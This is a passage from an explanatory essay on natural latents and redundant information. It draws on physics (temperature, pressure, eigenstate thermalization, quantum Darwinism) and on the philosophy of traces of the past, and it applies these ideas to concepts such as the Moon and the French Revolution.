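| | 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.24 |
| Cube with sides of 0.001 mm | 25 million | 0.016% | 0.05 |
| Cube with sides of 1 mm | 2.5 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0000005% | 0.0000015 |

A million atoms are not quite enough to determine the temperature to the nearest degree, because the estimate often falls close to the boundary where rounding switches between two whole degrees. This leaves about 0.6 bits of entropy in the rounded temperature. For the one-millimetre cube, the remaining entropy is about four millionths of a bit, so the rounded temperature is an excellent redund.

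The chunks don't all have to be gas. An atom in the steel wall of the container has about twice as much energy as a helium atom at the same temperature, because it also stores energy in the forces that hold it in place. The two materials still reach the same temperature, for a statistical reason. Let Ω₁(E₁) be the number of microscopic arrangements of the first chunk when it has energy E₁, and define Ω₂(E₂) likewise. If the chunks can exchange energy, nearly all their joint arrangements have the energy divided so that

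d ln Ω₁/dE₁ = d ln Ω₂/dE₂.

Each side of this equation equals 1/(kT), which is how physicists define temperature in general. The definition of a redund, Λ = fᵢ(Xᵢ), allows for such differences between materials because each chunk has its own function fᵢ, so we can use one rule to read the temperature from helium and another to read it from steel.

### Whether temperature explains the correlations

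In a gas at equilibrium, the probability of a microscopic state with energy E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), which is called the Boltzmann distribution. *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?* argues that even a superintelligence would use this distribution, because its measurements of the atoms would also have limited precision.

The mediation condition follows almost immediately. If we neglect the forces between atoms in different chunks, the total energy is the sum of the chunks' energies, so

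e^(−E/kT) = e^(−E₁/kT) × … × e^(−Eₙ/kT).

The probability of the whole state is then a product with one factor for each chunk, so the chunks are independent given the temperature. Forces between neighbouring atoms add some correlation near the boundaries. This correlation fades over a few atomic spacings in an ordinary gas, but other systems can need much larger chunks. *Locality of temperature* (2013) shows that a part of a system has the same well-defined temperature as the whole only on length scales where correlations are negligible. *Properties of thermal quantum states* (2018) describes one remedy, working out a small region's temperature from a larger region around it.

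The gas also can't be perfectly ideal. If the atoms never collided and the walls were smooth and rigid, every atom would keep its original speed, and there would be no chaos to bring the gas to equilibrium.

Chaos makes information about the past hard to recover but doesn't destroy it. Suppose we know that a litre of gas started in the left half of its box. That knowledge amounts to one bit per atom, or about 2.5 × 10²² bits. The laws of motion are reversible, so our uncertainty about the exact state never grows, even after the gas has filled the box and each chunk looks ordinary. That information must then lie in synergy, in correlations that involve a huge number of atoms at once and very fine digits of their positions and velocities. Temperature therefore explains nearly everything that two distant chunks have in common, but it doesn't make all the chunks exactly independent, although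 no realistic instrument could detect the difference.

### Conservation is a different property

Temperature is redundant because different parts of a system have the same temperature at one time. Conservation means only that the whole system has the same value at different times. It therefore does not by itself make information redundant, even though chaos leaves only conserved quantities predictable.

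Total energy is different because we cannot calculate it from a small part of the gas alone. The atoms in a cubic metre of helium at atmospheric pressure have about 150 kilojoules of kinetic energy, and those in a hall of 1,000 cubic metres at the same temperature and pressure have 1,000 times as much. A one-millimetre cube of the gas has the same properties in both. To calculate the total from the cube, we also need to know the container's volume and that the gas is in equilibrium. Just after hot gas enters one end of a cold tank, the total energy is already fixed, but we cannot work it out from the gas at the other end.

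Temperature can change while energy stays the same. Water can remain liquid at −10°C if nothing disturbs it. When it starts to freeze in an insulated flask, about an eighth of it turns to ice and the whole flask warms to 0°C, although no heat has entered.

The exact total energy can even be a worse latent than the temperature. Suppose the chunks are the two halves of an insulated box. If we know the exact total, we can measure the energy of one half and subtract to get the energy of the other, so the halves are strongly dependent. If the box can instead exchange heat with a large room, and we know only the room's temperature, the total can fluctuate and the halves are independent. As with the necklace of coloured beads, small chunks largely avoid this problem. With 1,000 equal chunks, the energies of any two have less than a millionth of a bit of mutual information given the exact total.

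To predict the state of the whole gas much later, we need three quantities: its energy, its number of atoms and the volume of its container. A single chunk gives only two, the energy per atom and the number of atoms per unit of volume. From these we can work out the temperature and the pressure, but not the size of the system.

### Pressure and the weight of the air

Pressure evens out because forces have to balance. If the gas on one side of a thin layer pushed harder than the gas on the other, the layer would accelerate towards the side with lower pressure, and gas would keep moving that way until the pressures matched.

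For a horizontal layer, the gas below must also support the layer's weight, so pressure falls with height. If the temperature is the same throughout, the pressure at height h is

p(h) = p₀ e^(−mgh/kT),

where p₀ is the pressure at the bottom, m is the mass of a molecule and g is the acceleration due to gravity. In air at 15°C, the pressure falls by about 0.012% over a metre and 11% over a kilometre.

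In a tall column of air, p₀ is therefore a redund, but the local pressure is not. To recover p₀ from a chunk at height h, we multiply the local pressure by e^(mgh/kT), so each chunk has its own function fᵢ even though all the chunks consist of the same gas. Weather stations make a similar correction when they report pressure at sea level. A barometer in Denver, about 1,600 metres up, reads roughly a sixth lower than one on the coast, and the correction lets forecasters compare the two.

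The correction requires us to know where the chunk is. An error of 100 metres in its height changes the estimate of p₀ by more than 1%, however many molecules the chunk contains. By contrast, a column of gas in equilibrium has the same temperature at every height, so we can read its temperature without knowing the height. (The real atmosphere gets colder with height because it is not in equilibrium.)

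### Conserved quantities that no small region reveals

Quantum mechanics gives an extreme example of quantities that are conserved but can't be read from a small part of the system. An *energy eigenstate* is a state with one exact energy, and nothing we can measure about it changes over time. A chain of 20 spins has 2²⁰ of these states, or about a million. For each one, the probability of finding the chain in that state never changes. Physicists represent the measurement that checks for a given state by a *projector*. As *Nonequilibrium symmetry-protected topological order* (2022) notes, every quantum system therefore has as many conservation laws as its Hilbert space has dimensions.

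Hardly any of this information is available locally. In *Quantum Error Correcting Codes in Eigenstates of Translation-Invariant Spin Chains*, Brandão, Crosson and colleagues (2017) consider chaotic systems in which neighbouring eigenstates look almost identical to any local measurement. They observe that these states form an approximate error-correcting code, which can survive damage to a group of adjacent spins. The eigenstate's identity is therefore weakly redundant, because we can still recover it after losing a small region, but it is far from strongly redundant.

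The direction of a magnet is the opposite case, because it is redundant but not conserved. If you cut a bar magnet into pieces, each piece has its north pole at the same end as the original, so you can read the direction from any piece. But a stronger magnet can reverse it, and in the Ising model heat keeps flipping individual spins, so the number pointing up keeps changing even while the majority direction stays the same.

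### Eigenstate thermalization

An isolated system in an energy eigenstate never changes, so it can't gradually settle into equilibrium. According to the *eigenstate thermalization hypothesis*, every small region of such a system already looks as if it were in equilibrium.

Dymarsky, Lashkari and Liu (2016), in *Subsystem Eigenstate Thermalization Hypothesis*, state this in terms of a region's *reduced density matrix*, which gives the probabilities of all possible measurements on the region. They propose that, for a region A of a chaotic system in an eigenstate with energy E,

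‖ρ_A − ρ_A(E)‖ ~ 1/√Ω(E).

Here ρ_A is the region's actual density matrix, ρ_A(E) is a universal one that varies smoothly with the energy, and Ω(E) is the density of energy levels, which grows exponentially with the size of the whole system. In a large system, ρ_A(E) depends only on the energy per unit of volume. Apart from a tiny error, the region's state contains none of the details that distinguish one eigenstate from another with nearly the same energy.

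They tested this on simulated chains of 12 to 17 spins by comparing regions of one to eight spins in neighbouring eigenstates. The typical difference shrank by a factor of about √2 with each spin added to the chain, as the hypothesis predicts. The largest difference among eigenstates near the middle of the energy range also shrank exponentially. According to *Eigenstate Thermalization Hypothesis with projective representation* (2025), numerical studies have confirmed the hypothesis in many kinds of systems.

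Part of this result doesn't depend on chaos. If we pick a random quantum state from a narrow range of energies containing d states, a region whose state space has d_A dimensions differs from its equilibrium state by at most ½ d_A/√d on average. For a region of ten spins and d = 2⁶⁰, that is about one part in two million. This holds because nearly all states in the range look alike locally. Dymarsky and colleagues stress that it doesn't explain how an unusual starting state would reach equilibrium.

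The hypothesis implies that the energy density determines the state of each region, but redundancy also requires that we can infer the energy density from the region. A density matrix gives the probabilities of measurement outcomes, so one measurement of four spins reveals about as little about the energy density as the speeds of a few atoms reveal about a gas's temperature. We need a region with many spins so that we can average over them, as we did in the gas, but that region can still be a small part of the system.

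### How much one eigenstate contains

Garrison and Grover (2015), in *Does a single eigenstate encode the full Hamiltonian?*, argue that a small region of one eigenstate contains much more than a temperature. Their reasoning is easiest to follow in a classical system. Suppose we know how often each arrangement C of a region occurs at a known temperature. Since P(C) is proportional to e^(−E(C)/kT), we can work backwards to its energy,

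E(C) = −kT ln P(C) + constant.

Once we know the energy of every arrangement, we can calculate the region's behavior at any other temperature. In the quantum version, we take the logarithm of the region's density matrix to recover its Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how the region changes over time. Squaring the density matrix and rescaling the result gives the equilibrium state at half the temperature.

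Garrison and Grover tested this on chains of up to 21 spins. They used four spins in a single eigenstate to predict several measurable quantities over a range of temperatures, and the predictions matched the correct curves well for such a small system. The method fails for eigenstates at infinite temperature, where all the arrangements are equally likely, so their energies can't be inferred from their frequencies.

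They also found that when the region is a fixed fraction f of the chain, its energy varies less than it would at equilibrium. The variance is 1 − f times the equilibrium value, so a third of the chain has only two-thirds of the expected variance. This happens because the energy of the whole chain is exact, as with the two halves of the insulated box. They expect measurements unrelated to conserved quantities to give their equilibrium values in regions of up to half the system.

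Qi and Ranard (2017), in *Determining a local Hamiltonian from a single eigenstate*, showed that one can often recover the Hamiltonian without assuming eigenstate thermalization. The Hamiltonian has an exact value in each of its eigenstates, so its variance there is zero. They therefore look for a sum of local terms with zero variance in the given eigenstate, and if there is only one, up to scale, it must be the Hamiltonian. For a chain of 12 spins in which each interacts with its neighbours, the Hamiltonian has 144 parameters, whereas a general state has about 8,000, so the state contains plenty of information to identify the Hamiltonian. Their program recovered randomly chosen Hamiltonians with an error of about 10⁻¹⁰.

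This method normally uses correlations from the whole chain, and a smaller region gives only an approximate answer in some cases. It also fails if the system has another conserved quantity O made up of local terms. Adding any multiple of O to the Hamiltonian leaves the eigenstates the same, so the state isn't enough to identify the correct Hamiltonian.

Physicists have since extended the hypothesis to other systems. *Eigenstate Thermalization in 1+1-Dimensional SU(2) Lattice Gauge Theory Coupled with Dynamical Fermions* (2025) concludes, similarly to Garrison and Grover, that in a simplified model from particle physics, one eigenstate's density matrix for a region would determine those at all other energies. *Subsystem Thermalization and Work Statistical Characterizations of Floquet Dynamics* (2026) applies the idea to typical states of periodically driven systems, which matters because most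 real systems are not in a single eigenstate.

If the same forces act throughout a material, every suitable region encodes them, so the laws are redundant information for somebody who doesn't know them. But inferring the laws from a small region would require many copies of the state, whereas a single large chunk is enough to find the temperature.

### Systems that remember more than a temperature

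Some systems have so many conserved quantities that temperature doesn't summarize them adequately. When two identical balls collide head-on and elastically, they swap velocities, so the list of velocities in a row of such balls never changes. If the velocities are well mixed along a very long row, their whole distribution can be estimated from any long stretch, and it could have almost any shape.

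*Quench dynamics and relaxation in isolated integrable quantum spin chains* (Essler and Fagotti, 2016) describes a real counterpart, the "quantum Newton's cradle". Experimenters disturbed clouds of ultracold atoms and found that those free to move in two or three dimensions quickly approached equilibrium, while those confined to one dimension behaved very differently. They attributed the difference to approximate conservation laws.

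Theorists describe the final state of such systems with a *generalised Gibbs ensemble*, which adds a term for each relevant conserved quantity to the energy in the Boltzmann distribution. *Equilibration, thermalisation, and the emergence of statistical mechanics in closed quantum systems* (2015) notes that the number of conserved quantities that are local in some sense can grow in proportion to the system's size. Unlike the projectors, these quantities can affect the state of small regions, so redundant information about them may exist. But that information may not fit into the short summary that the natural abstraction hypothesis requires.

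### A temperature known in advance

Even in a gas, whether temperature counts as shared information depends on what we already know. If we know the exact temperature, the mutual information between two chunks of the gas is zero. Similarly, genomes share almost no information for a geneticist who already knows how common every mutation is.

Suppose instead that our uncertainty about the temperature is normally distributed and each chunk contains a million atoms. If the standard deviation is ten degrees, two chunks share about 4.9 bits of information. If a thermostat reduces the standard deviation to a tenth of a degree, they share less than 0.02 bits, although the gas may be the same.

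However, the relative error of √(2/(3N)) doesn't depend on prior beliefs, only on how the atoms behave at each temperature. Someone who knows the temperature can still recognise that any chunk would have revealed it to someone who didn't. It seems reasonable to base the concept of temperature on this wider set of possibilities, since people use the same concept for many rooms and many days. But we have to choose that set before applying the redundancy criterion.

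### Gases that have not reached equilibrium

A heated room has no single temperature, but each small part of it can have one, because small parts reach equilibrium much faster than large ones. In still air, heat takes roughly a twentieth of a second to spread a millimetre but about 14 hours to spread a metre. Moving air usually mixes a room faster than this. Physicists therefore divide a flowing gas into small cells and give each its own temperature, density and velocity, which change as the gas moves.

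Something similar happens in chaotic quantum systems. *Universality of Quantum Information in Chaotic CFTs* (Lashkari, Dymarsky and Liu, 2017) argues that if the energy density varies slowly from place to place, each region still looks like part of a system in equilibrium at that region's energy density.

Information about a local temperature is redundant within a cell and perhaps in its neighbours, but a distant cell may not contain it. Even a steady flow of heat can remove the strong redundancy. Suppose a metal bar has one end in hot water and the other in cold water, both at unknown temperatures. Once the flow settles, the temperature changes evenly along the bar. The temperature of one thin slice at a known position fits many combinations of end temperatures, but the temperatures of two slices at different known positions determine that of every other slice.

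## Why past events leave many traces

A settled gas has the same temperature in many places at one moment, and many places can likewise contain information about a single earlier event. If someone walks along a beach at noon, then at one o'clock the footprints, the sand in the walker's shoes and a stranger's photograph each show that the walk took place. At eleven o'clock, there was no similar set of separate facts that would each have been enough to predict the walk.

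### Footprints and common causes

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach discussed footprints in *The Direction of Time* (1956). Wind and waves smooth sand out, so a foot-shaped hollow is very unlikely to form by itself. We infer that something outside the sand acted on it earlier.

Reichenbach also explained why separate traces agree. Suppose two actors fall ill on the same evening, perhaps because they shared a bad dinner. The dinner is a *common cause* if a bad dinner makes each illness more likely and the illnesses are independent given whether the dinner was bad.

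If one dinner in 100 is bad, and each actor falls ill after 90% of bad dinners and 1% of good ones, then learning that one actor is ill raises the chance that the other is ill from 1.9% to 43%. It also raises the chance that the dinner was bad from 1% to 48%, and learning that both are ill raises it to 99%. If the theatre cancels the play because both actors are ill, the cancellation is a common effect of the illnesses, but it can't explain why both actors fell ill. Reichenbach thought that this difference between causes and effects gives time its direction.

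### Lewis and the broken egg

Lewis (1979) made a stronger claim in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. He defined a *determinant* of a fact as a minimal set of conditions that, given the laws of nature, together guarantee it. He suggested that most facts have very few determinants at any earlier time and a huge number at any later time, and called this the *asymmetry of overdetermination*.

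In Lewis's example, President Nixon presses a button to launch nuclear missiles, but the signal fails. The button has a fingerprint on it, a tape recorder has picked up the click, and light is carrying an image of his finger into space. Removing every trace would take a separate miracle for each, whereas a tiny change in Nixon's brain beforehand could have stopped him from pressing the button. Lewis also cites Karl Popper's example of a wave that spreads out from a point, where every small piece of the wave determines what happened at the source. Waves that converge on a point from all directions would obey the same laws, but we never see them.

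*Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* (Elga 2001) showed that the laws alone don't make past events exact redunds over many separate sets of traces, contrary to what Lewis's view implies. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it has cooked. We then move a few of the pan's molecules very slightly at 8:05 and calculate backwards. For the egg to return to its shell, vibrations in the pan and the air would have to converge on it in perfect coordination, and our change disrupts that coordination. The egg therefore stays in the pan, and as we go further back it cools and rots.

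When this history is read forwards, a puddle of rotten slime gradually turns into a fresh fried egg. Gretta's memory of cracking the egg and her neighbour's video of her doing so are both false, and formed through equally absurd coincidences. But this history breaks no laws before 8:05, and it ends with the kitchen in almost exactly its actual state. So the traces and the laws together don't guarantee that anyone cracked an egg.

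Jeffrey Dunn defends Lewis by proposing that the laws should also include the second law of thermodynamics, under which entropy tends to increase. He thereby seems to concede that the exact laws of motion are not enough. Lewis regretted that he did not know how to connect his asymmetry with entropy.

### A past with low entropy

The physical entropy of a system measures how many microscopic arrangements fit its large-scale appearance. Physicists treat all the arrangements that fit a fried egg's present appearance as equally likely, and so predict that the egg will cool. But the laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, so the same assumption implies that the egg probably came from slime and was cooler in the past too.

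In *Time and Chance* (2000), the philosopher David Albert avoids this conclusion by adding the *past hypothesis*, the assumption that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. Elga's history is then possible but extremely improbable. Each good trace of the egg's cracking leaves almost no uncertainty about it, although the cracking is not an exact redund.

Albert also explains how one small fact can be enough to infer a past event. To work out whether a billiard ball has hit another in the last ten seconds from the present state of the table alone, we might need the position and velocity of every ball. But if we know the ball was moving ten seconds ago on a frictionless table and is at rest now, we know it hit something. Albert calls its earlier motion a *ready condition*. Smooth sand and unexposed film are others. We may know about one ready condition from another record, which has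 its own ready condition, and so on back to the past hypothesis.

We don't know how things will end up, so we usually have to calculate the future from the present. Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, distinguish systems that can provide information about both the past and the future from a type that relies on the second law and provides information only about the past. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* calls these "computer-type" and "photograph-type" memories, and illustrates them with the weather. A forecast needs precise measurements from around the world and becomes unreliable after about a week, whereas we can read in an old logbook how much rain fell on a certain day 100 years ago.

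Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead from a few measurements, so the difference between past and future isn't absolute. But Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, argue that a memory should work without being fine-tuned to the exact state of the system it records. A "memory" of the future would fail this test, because a small change in the recorded system would upset its coordination with the memory.

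### Why traces are so common

In *Memory and entropy*, Rovelli (2020) asks why there are so many traces that nobody made on purpose. He imagines heavy balls flying around a room where pendulums hang almost at rest. Occasionally a ball hits a pendulum, which then swings for a while. A swinging pendulum is a trace of a past collision and carries no information about future ones.

This requires three things. The balls must have more energy on average than the pendulums, the two groups must interact rarely enough to stay that way, and friction must take a long time to stop a pendulum. If T_e is the temperature of the balls (treating their average energy as heat), T_m that of the pendulums and C_m the pendulums' heat capacity, the information I they can store has the limit

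I < C_m(T_e − T_m)² / (kT_eT_m) × (1 − e^(−τ_m/τ_em)).

Here τ_m is how long a pendulum takes to settle, and τ_em is how long the two groups take to reach the same temperature. The limit is zero when the groups have the same temperature.

The formula limits the total information the pendulums can store, but it doesn't determine whether they store a million different facts or a million copies of one fact. For one fact to be copied many times, a single event has to affect many things that were each in a ready condition. Making these copies produces very little heat. According to Rovelli's *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024), a trace that fixes an amount of information I must raise entropy by about kI. At room temperature, a million one-bit traces would therefore produce about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules of heat, less than the energy of 8,000 photons of green light.

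This reasoning risks circularity. We trust records because we think entropy was low in the past, but we think so largely because of records. Wolpert, Rovelli and Scharnhorst (2025), in *Disentangling Boltzmann Brains, the Time-Asymmetry of Memory, and the Second Law*, warn that arguments about the reliability of memory, the past hypothesis and the second law often tacitly depend on one another. It is therefore best to treat the low-entropy past here as a premise that explains traces, since traces alone can't prove it.

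### Historical science

The philosopher Carol Cleland uses Lewis's asymmetry to defend sciences such as geology and palaeontology against the charge that they are inferior because they can't repeat the events they study. In *Methodological and Epistemic Differences between Historical Science and Experimental Science* (2002), she argues that researchers in these fields instead propose rival explanations and look for a "smoking gun", a trace that clearly favours one.

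One of her examples is the extinction of the dinosaurs. Geologists found unusually high amounts of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust but common in meteorites, in a thin layer of clay at sites as far apart as Italy and New Zealand. They also found quartz grains with damage typical of an enormous impact. Somebody who had never seen the Italian clay could have inferred the impact from evidence at another site.

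Elga's objection does little harm to this account, because a geologist only needs traces that make an impact very probable, not certain. A more serious limit is that traces decay. *Redundant Records of the Past* (Strasberg, 2026) quotes estimates that between one in 16,000 and one in 80 million *Tyrannosaurus rex* individuals left a recoverable fossil. Lewis could reply that the others left traces too small or scattered for anyone to read, but people can't use such traces to form a shared concept.

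### Counting the records

The physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory of *quantum Darwinism* gives a way to count records. A quantum object can be in a *superposition* of two positions, in which the two possibilities can interfere with each other. When light scatters off the object, the light becomes correlated with its position and the interference can no longer be observed, a process called *decoherence*. Zurek added that the light carries away many copies of the position, so different people can learn where the object is without disturbing it. The name compares the properties that leave many copies, such as position, to the fittest variants in evolution.

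As Zurek (2022), in *Quantum Theory of the Classical*, points out, we get most of our information about the world from photons, and our eyes catch only a tiny fraction of those that an object scatters. We can divide this light, or any other environment, into fragments. Let H_S be the object's entropy after decoherence, and let f_δ be the smallest fraction of the environment that supplies all but a fraction δ of this information. The redundancy is

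R_δ = 1/f_δ,

which is the number of separate fragments that each supply nearly everything.

Suppose an object is equally likely to be in either of two positions, and each scattered photon ends up in a slightly different state depending on which. The *overlap* of the photon's two possible states is 1 if they are identical and 0 if a measurement can always tell them apart. If the overlap is 0.9 for one photon, it is 0.9ⁿ for n photons, because overlaps multiply:

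| Photons in a fragment | Overlap | Missing information (δ) | Error rate of the best measurement | Fragments in a million photons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 71% | 28% | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 9% | 3% | 100,000 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1% | 0.4% | 50,000 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.002% | 0.0007% | 20,000 |

A single photon is a poor record of the position, but a group of 50 is almost perfect, so a million photons contain about 20,000 such records. If we require much more accurate records, we get only moderately fewer of them. As with rolls of a die, the position is strongly redundant only if we group the photons. It is also a mediator, because the photons are independent once we know the position. The position is therefore very nearly a natural latent over the groups.

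### A grain of dust in sunlight

Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, applied the theory to a small sphere lit from one direction by a hot source such as the Sun. The number of records grows in proportion to time:

R_δ = (t/τ_D) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)],

where τ_D is the time decoherence takes. They estimated that a grain of dust one micrometre across leaves about 100 million records of its position after a microsecond in sunlight.

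This number seems far too high. Full sunlight delivers about 6 × 10²¹ photons per square metre per second, so only about 5,000 strike a grain of that size in a microsecond. Each record needs at least about one scattered photon, so there can't be many more than several thousand records. The error probably comes from applying a formula for spheres much smaller than the wavelength of light, in which scattering grows as the sixth power of the radius, to a one-micrometre grain, which is wider than a wavelength of visible light. Even at one record per photon, the grain would leave 100 million records in about a fiftieth of a second, so the general conclusion still holds.

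Riedel and Zurek also found that light arriving equally from all directions leaves no redundant records, although it still causes decoherence. The light has to start in a ready condition too, because scattering can't make any recognisable difference to photons whose directions are already completely random. In the same way, a footprint would be impossible to find on a beach that a crowd had just trampled.

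### Laboratory tests

Researchers tested quantum Darwinism in 2018 and 2019 with photons and with defects in diamond. *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits* (Zhu, Salice and colleagues, 2025) describes the evidence from those experiments as limited and reports two larger tests on a superconducting chip.

The first experiment used 12 qubits. Two served as the object, and the other ten stood in for photons, interacting with the object but not with one another. The strength of each interaction was random, so each "photon" was an imperfect record of the object. As the researchers included more of these ten qubits, the measured states of the object clustered more tightly around the two alternatives that the theory predicts.

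The second test used nine qubits: one as the object, four as its environment and four to disturb the environment. With the disturbance switched off, any one environment qubit supplied about one bit, which was all the classical information about the object, and two or three together supplied no more. All four had 1.83 bits of mutual information with the object, close to the theoretical two bits. The second bit comes from quantum correlations, which are accessible only with the whole environment. The information still levelled off at one bit under small disturbances.

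These results confirm the theory's description of what happens when an object interacts with its surroundings in this way. However, the researchers chose the interactions, so the experiment can't show how common they are in nature.

### How records disappear

In *The rise and fall of redundancy in decoherence and quantum Darwinism* (2012), Riedel, Zurek and Zwolak simulated an object surrounded by 16 spins. The object's interactions with the spins were typically 100 times as strong as the spins' interactions with one another. By time 10, in the simulation's units, a few spins were enough to determine the object's state. By time 150, interactions among the spins had begun to mix this information, and by time 500 an observer needed almost half of the spins to learn anything about the object.

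The information still existed at the end, but it had become synergistic. Nearly all possible quantum states of a large system are like this, so the highly redundant states we see around us are exceptional. Photons keep their records because they barely interact with one another, whereas air molecules collide constantly. This helps explain why we can see a chair across a room but can't find it by studying the air beside us.

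Strasberg argues that physicists should look for records of an object's past, whereas the usual definitions require the environment to reveal its present state. Fossils, for example, are evidence of dinosaurs, which no longer exist. He simulated 4,000 atoms passing one by one through a box that started in a superposition of holding no photons and holding two. By the end the box was almost certainly empty, so no atom could reveal anything further about its present state. But a group of eight early atoms still gave a good indication of how many photons the box had held at the start. Records of an object's past can therefore survive changes that leave no redundant information about its present state.

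### What counts as an objective record

Quantum mutual information can include correlations that no measurement of a fragment would reveal, so some physicists prefer a stricter standard called *spectrum broadcast structure*. It requires that a measurement of any one fragment be able to distinguish perfectly between the object's possible states, and that the fragments be independent of one another given the object's state. These two requirements are essentially the redundancy and mediation conditions for a natural latent.

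Strasberg's own definition requires records that someone could actually measure, but allows them to be correlated. In his example of records that are too strongly correlated, every particle in an environment has the same small chance of recording an event wrongly, and if one is wrong, they all are. Similarly, if a hundred newspapers reprint one agency's story, each is a good guide to what happened, but reading more of them never corrects a mistake. The agency's story is a better latent than the event, because readers can recover it exactly from any of the newspapers and it explains why their errors match.

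Even the strictest standard doesn't guarantee that people can read a record. Strasberg notes that in Riedel and Zurek's calculation, the information is in tiny phase shifts in the light, which our eyes can't detect. We see everyday objects mainly because large things affect the brightness, colour and direction of light in obvious ways. All these definitions also take the division into fragments as given, so the general problem of choosing a partition applies to them.

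### Branches of the quantum state

Riedel (2016), in *Classical Branch Structure from Spatial Redundancy in a Many-Body Wavefunction*, uses redundancy to decide which facts are classical. The quantum state of a large system is often a sum of *branches*, such as one in which a detector clicked and one in which it didn't. Physicists can usually recognise branches but have no agreed definition of them, and a state can be split into a sum in infinitely many ways.

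Riedel assumes only that the system consists of many small sites in space. Two separate regions F and F′ record the same fact if, for each possible result i,

Π_i^F |ψ⟩ = Π_i^F′ |ψ⟩.

Here |ψ⟩ is the state of the whole system, and Π_i^F keeps only the part of it in which region F shows result i. Checking either region therefore picks out the same branch. This is the quantum counterpart of the exact-redund condition f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) and the closest parallel in physics to Wentworth's criterion.

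Two quantum facts can each have many records and still be incompatible, so that no branch has a definite value for both. This can't happen in the classical version, where two facts that can each be read from every chunk can also be read together. Riedel's example is an error-correcting code devised by Peter Shor. We can picture its qubits in a rectangular grid, where every row records the first fact and every column records the second. Each row crosses every column, so measuring a record of one fact disturbs all the records of the other. A grid with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has 1,000 records of each fact, and the two facts are still incompatible.

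Riedel proved that this kind of conflict requires records that overlap extensively. For any fixed distance ℓ, all facts with at least three records are compatible if each record fits inside a sphere of radius ℓ and is at least ℓ from the fact's other records. Together, these facts define a single set of branches. Two records aren't enough, because a pair of entangled qubits can record two incompatible facts at once.

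The theorem assumes perfect records, and Riedel had not shown that the branches remain stable when records contain small errors. The theorem also leaves ℓ unspecified. Riedel suggests, half seriously, the size of a human brain, about 20 centimetres. *Emergence of outcomes in quantum mechanics* (2019) notes that it is unclear whether the definition needs such a length. The choice of ℓ matters because a fact with many records at one scale can be incompatible with a fact whose records are much larger, and redundancy alone doesn't determine which of the two is classical.

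## Unique objects, single events and rare kinds

People have concepts of unique objects such as the Moon, single events such as the French Revolution, and rare kinds such as extinct species known from only two fossils. If good abstractions are information found in many places, we have to work out what the places are in these cases. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, a post by a researcher learning the theory of natural latents, asks for a better account of the difference between a category, such as balls, and a single instance, such as a particular ball called Bluey.

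The repeated information could be in any of three sets of chunks:

- the members of a kind, such as individual dogs
- the parts of one object, or the same object at different times
- separate traces of one event, such as a footprint and a photograph

### Dogs, the Moon and the French Revolution

Wentworth and Lorell suggest checking informally whether a candidate latent meets the mediation and redundancy conditions. A single dog is too small a chunk to show the general properties of dogs, because it might have three legs when dogs usually have four. Random sets of 1,000 dogs work much better, since each gives a good estimate of what dogs are generally like. Once we know that, one set helps little in predicting another, unless some dogs in the two sets are close relatives.

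Wentworth and Lorell use a wooden chair as an example of a single object. If we know the chair's shape, we can work out where the rest of it is from the position and orientation of any one part. Position and orientation are therefore a latent across the chair's parts. The shape is a latent over time, since we can observe it today or next week. They suggest that the chair is one thing because it has both latents.

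The Moon meets the redundancy criterion in the same way. Someone with a map of the Moon can work out where it is and which way it faces from the position and orientation of any large boulder on it. Photographs from 1969 and from last night show the same large craters. Rock type is less redundant across the Moon's parts, because its dark plains and pale highlands consist of different rock, so a sample of one can be a poor guide to the other.

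The French Revolution is a harder case. *Are there historical structures?* (2007) describes it as "a huge constellation of events and actions", and these share little information that we could learn from each one. Nobody could work out from the opening of the States General in 1789 that Robespierre would be executed in 1794. The events also caused one another, so no short summary makes them independent.

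Separate traces of an event meet the redundancy criterion better, for the reasons given in the previous section. Archives in Lyon and Bordeaux, for example, each show that the monarchy fell. Rudé (1961) notes in *Interpretations of the French Revolution* that even the most quarrelsome historians accept the main events, but "precious little else". They disagree about when the Revolution began and ended, and whether it was one revolution or several. Alphonse Aulard's history runs from 1789 to 1804. Albert Mathiez's runs from 1787 to July 1794 and divides the period into four revolutions. Georges Lefebvre added a peasant revolution with its own origins and course.

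We should expect roughly this if redundancy matters. Many traces agree that the monarchy fell, but they don't settle which events belong together. Wentworth and Lorell describe another source of redundancy in the case of laws. People invent laws, but anyone can learn them from many different citizens, police officers and courts. Likewise, almost any French schoolteacher could tell us roughly what "the French Revolution" covers. That makes the usual grouping a redundant fact about how people speak, even if historians could have grouped the events differently.

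*Ontology of the French Revolution* (2009) distinguishes the Revolution, a single historical thing, from "revolution", the kind it belongs to. Alexis de Tocqueville made a claim about the kind when he concluded that a bad government is usually in most danger as it begins to reform. We need other revolutions to test that claim, and there aren't many.

### Why the chunks have to be named

Each of these cases meets the criterion for some set of chunks, but if any set is allowed, the criterion excludes almost nothing. The object made of random bits of Jupiter, Mars and somebody's hat fails when the chunks are its own parts. But it passes when the chunks are copies of the podcast transcript, because every copy contains its description. By that standard, anything written down twice would be a good abstraction.

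Switching between sets of chunks also changes what we can predict. Suppose a dog called Fido bites a postman in front of 100 witnesses. The bite is redundant over the witnesses, so we can learn about it from any of them. But we would need redundancy over time to infer that Fido bites every day, and redundancy over dogs to infer that dogs generally bite postmen.

The uniqueness theorem for natural latents doesn't connect these cases, because it applies only to latents over the same chunks. The Moon's present position and its pattern of craters are different latents, although we use one name for the object that has both. A claim that a concept is natural is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the chunks.

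### How much two fossils reveal

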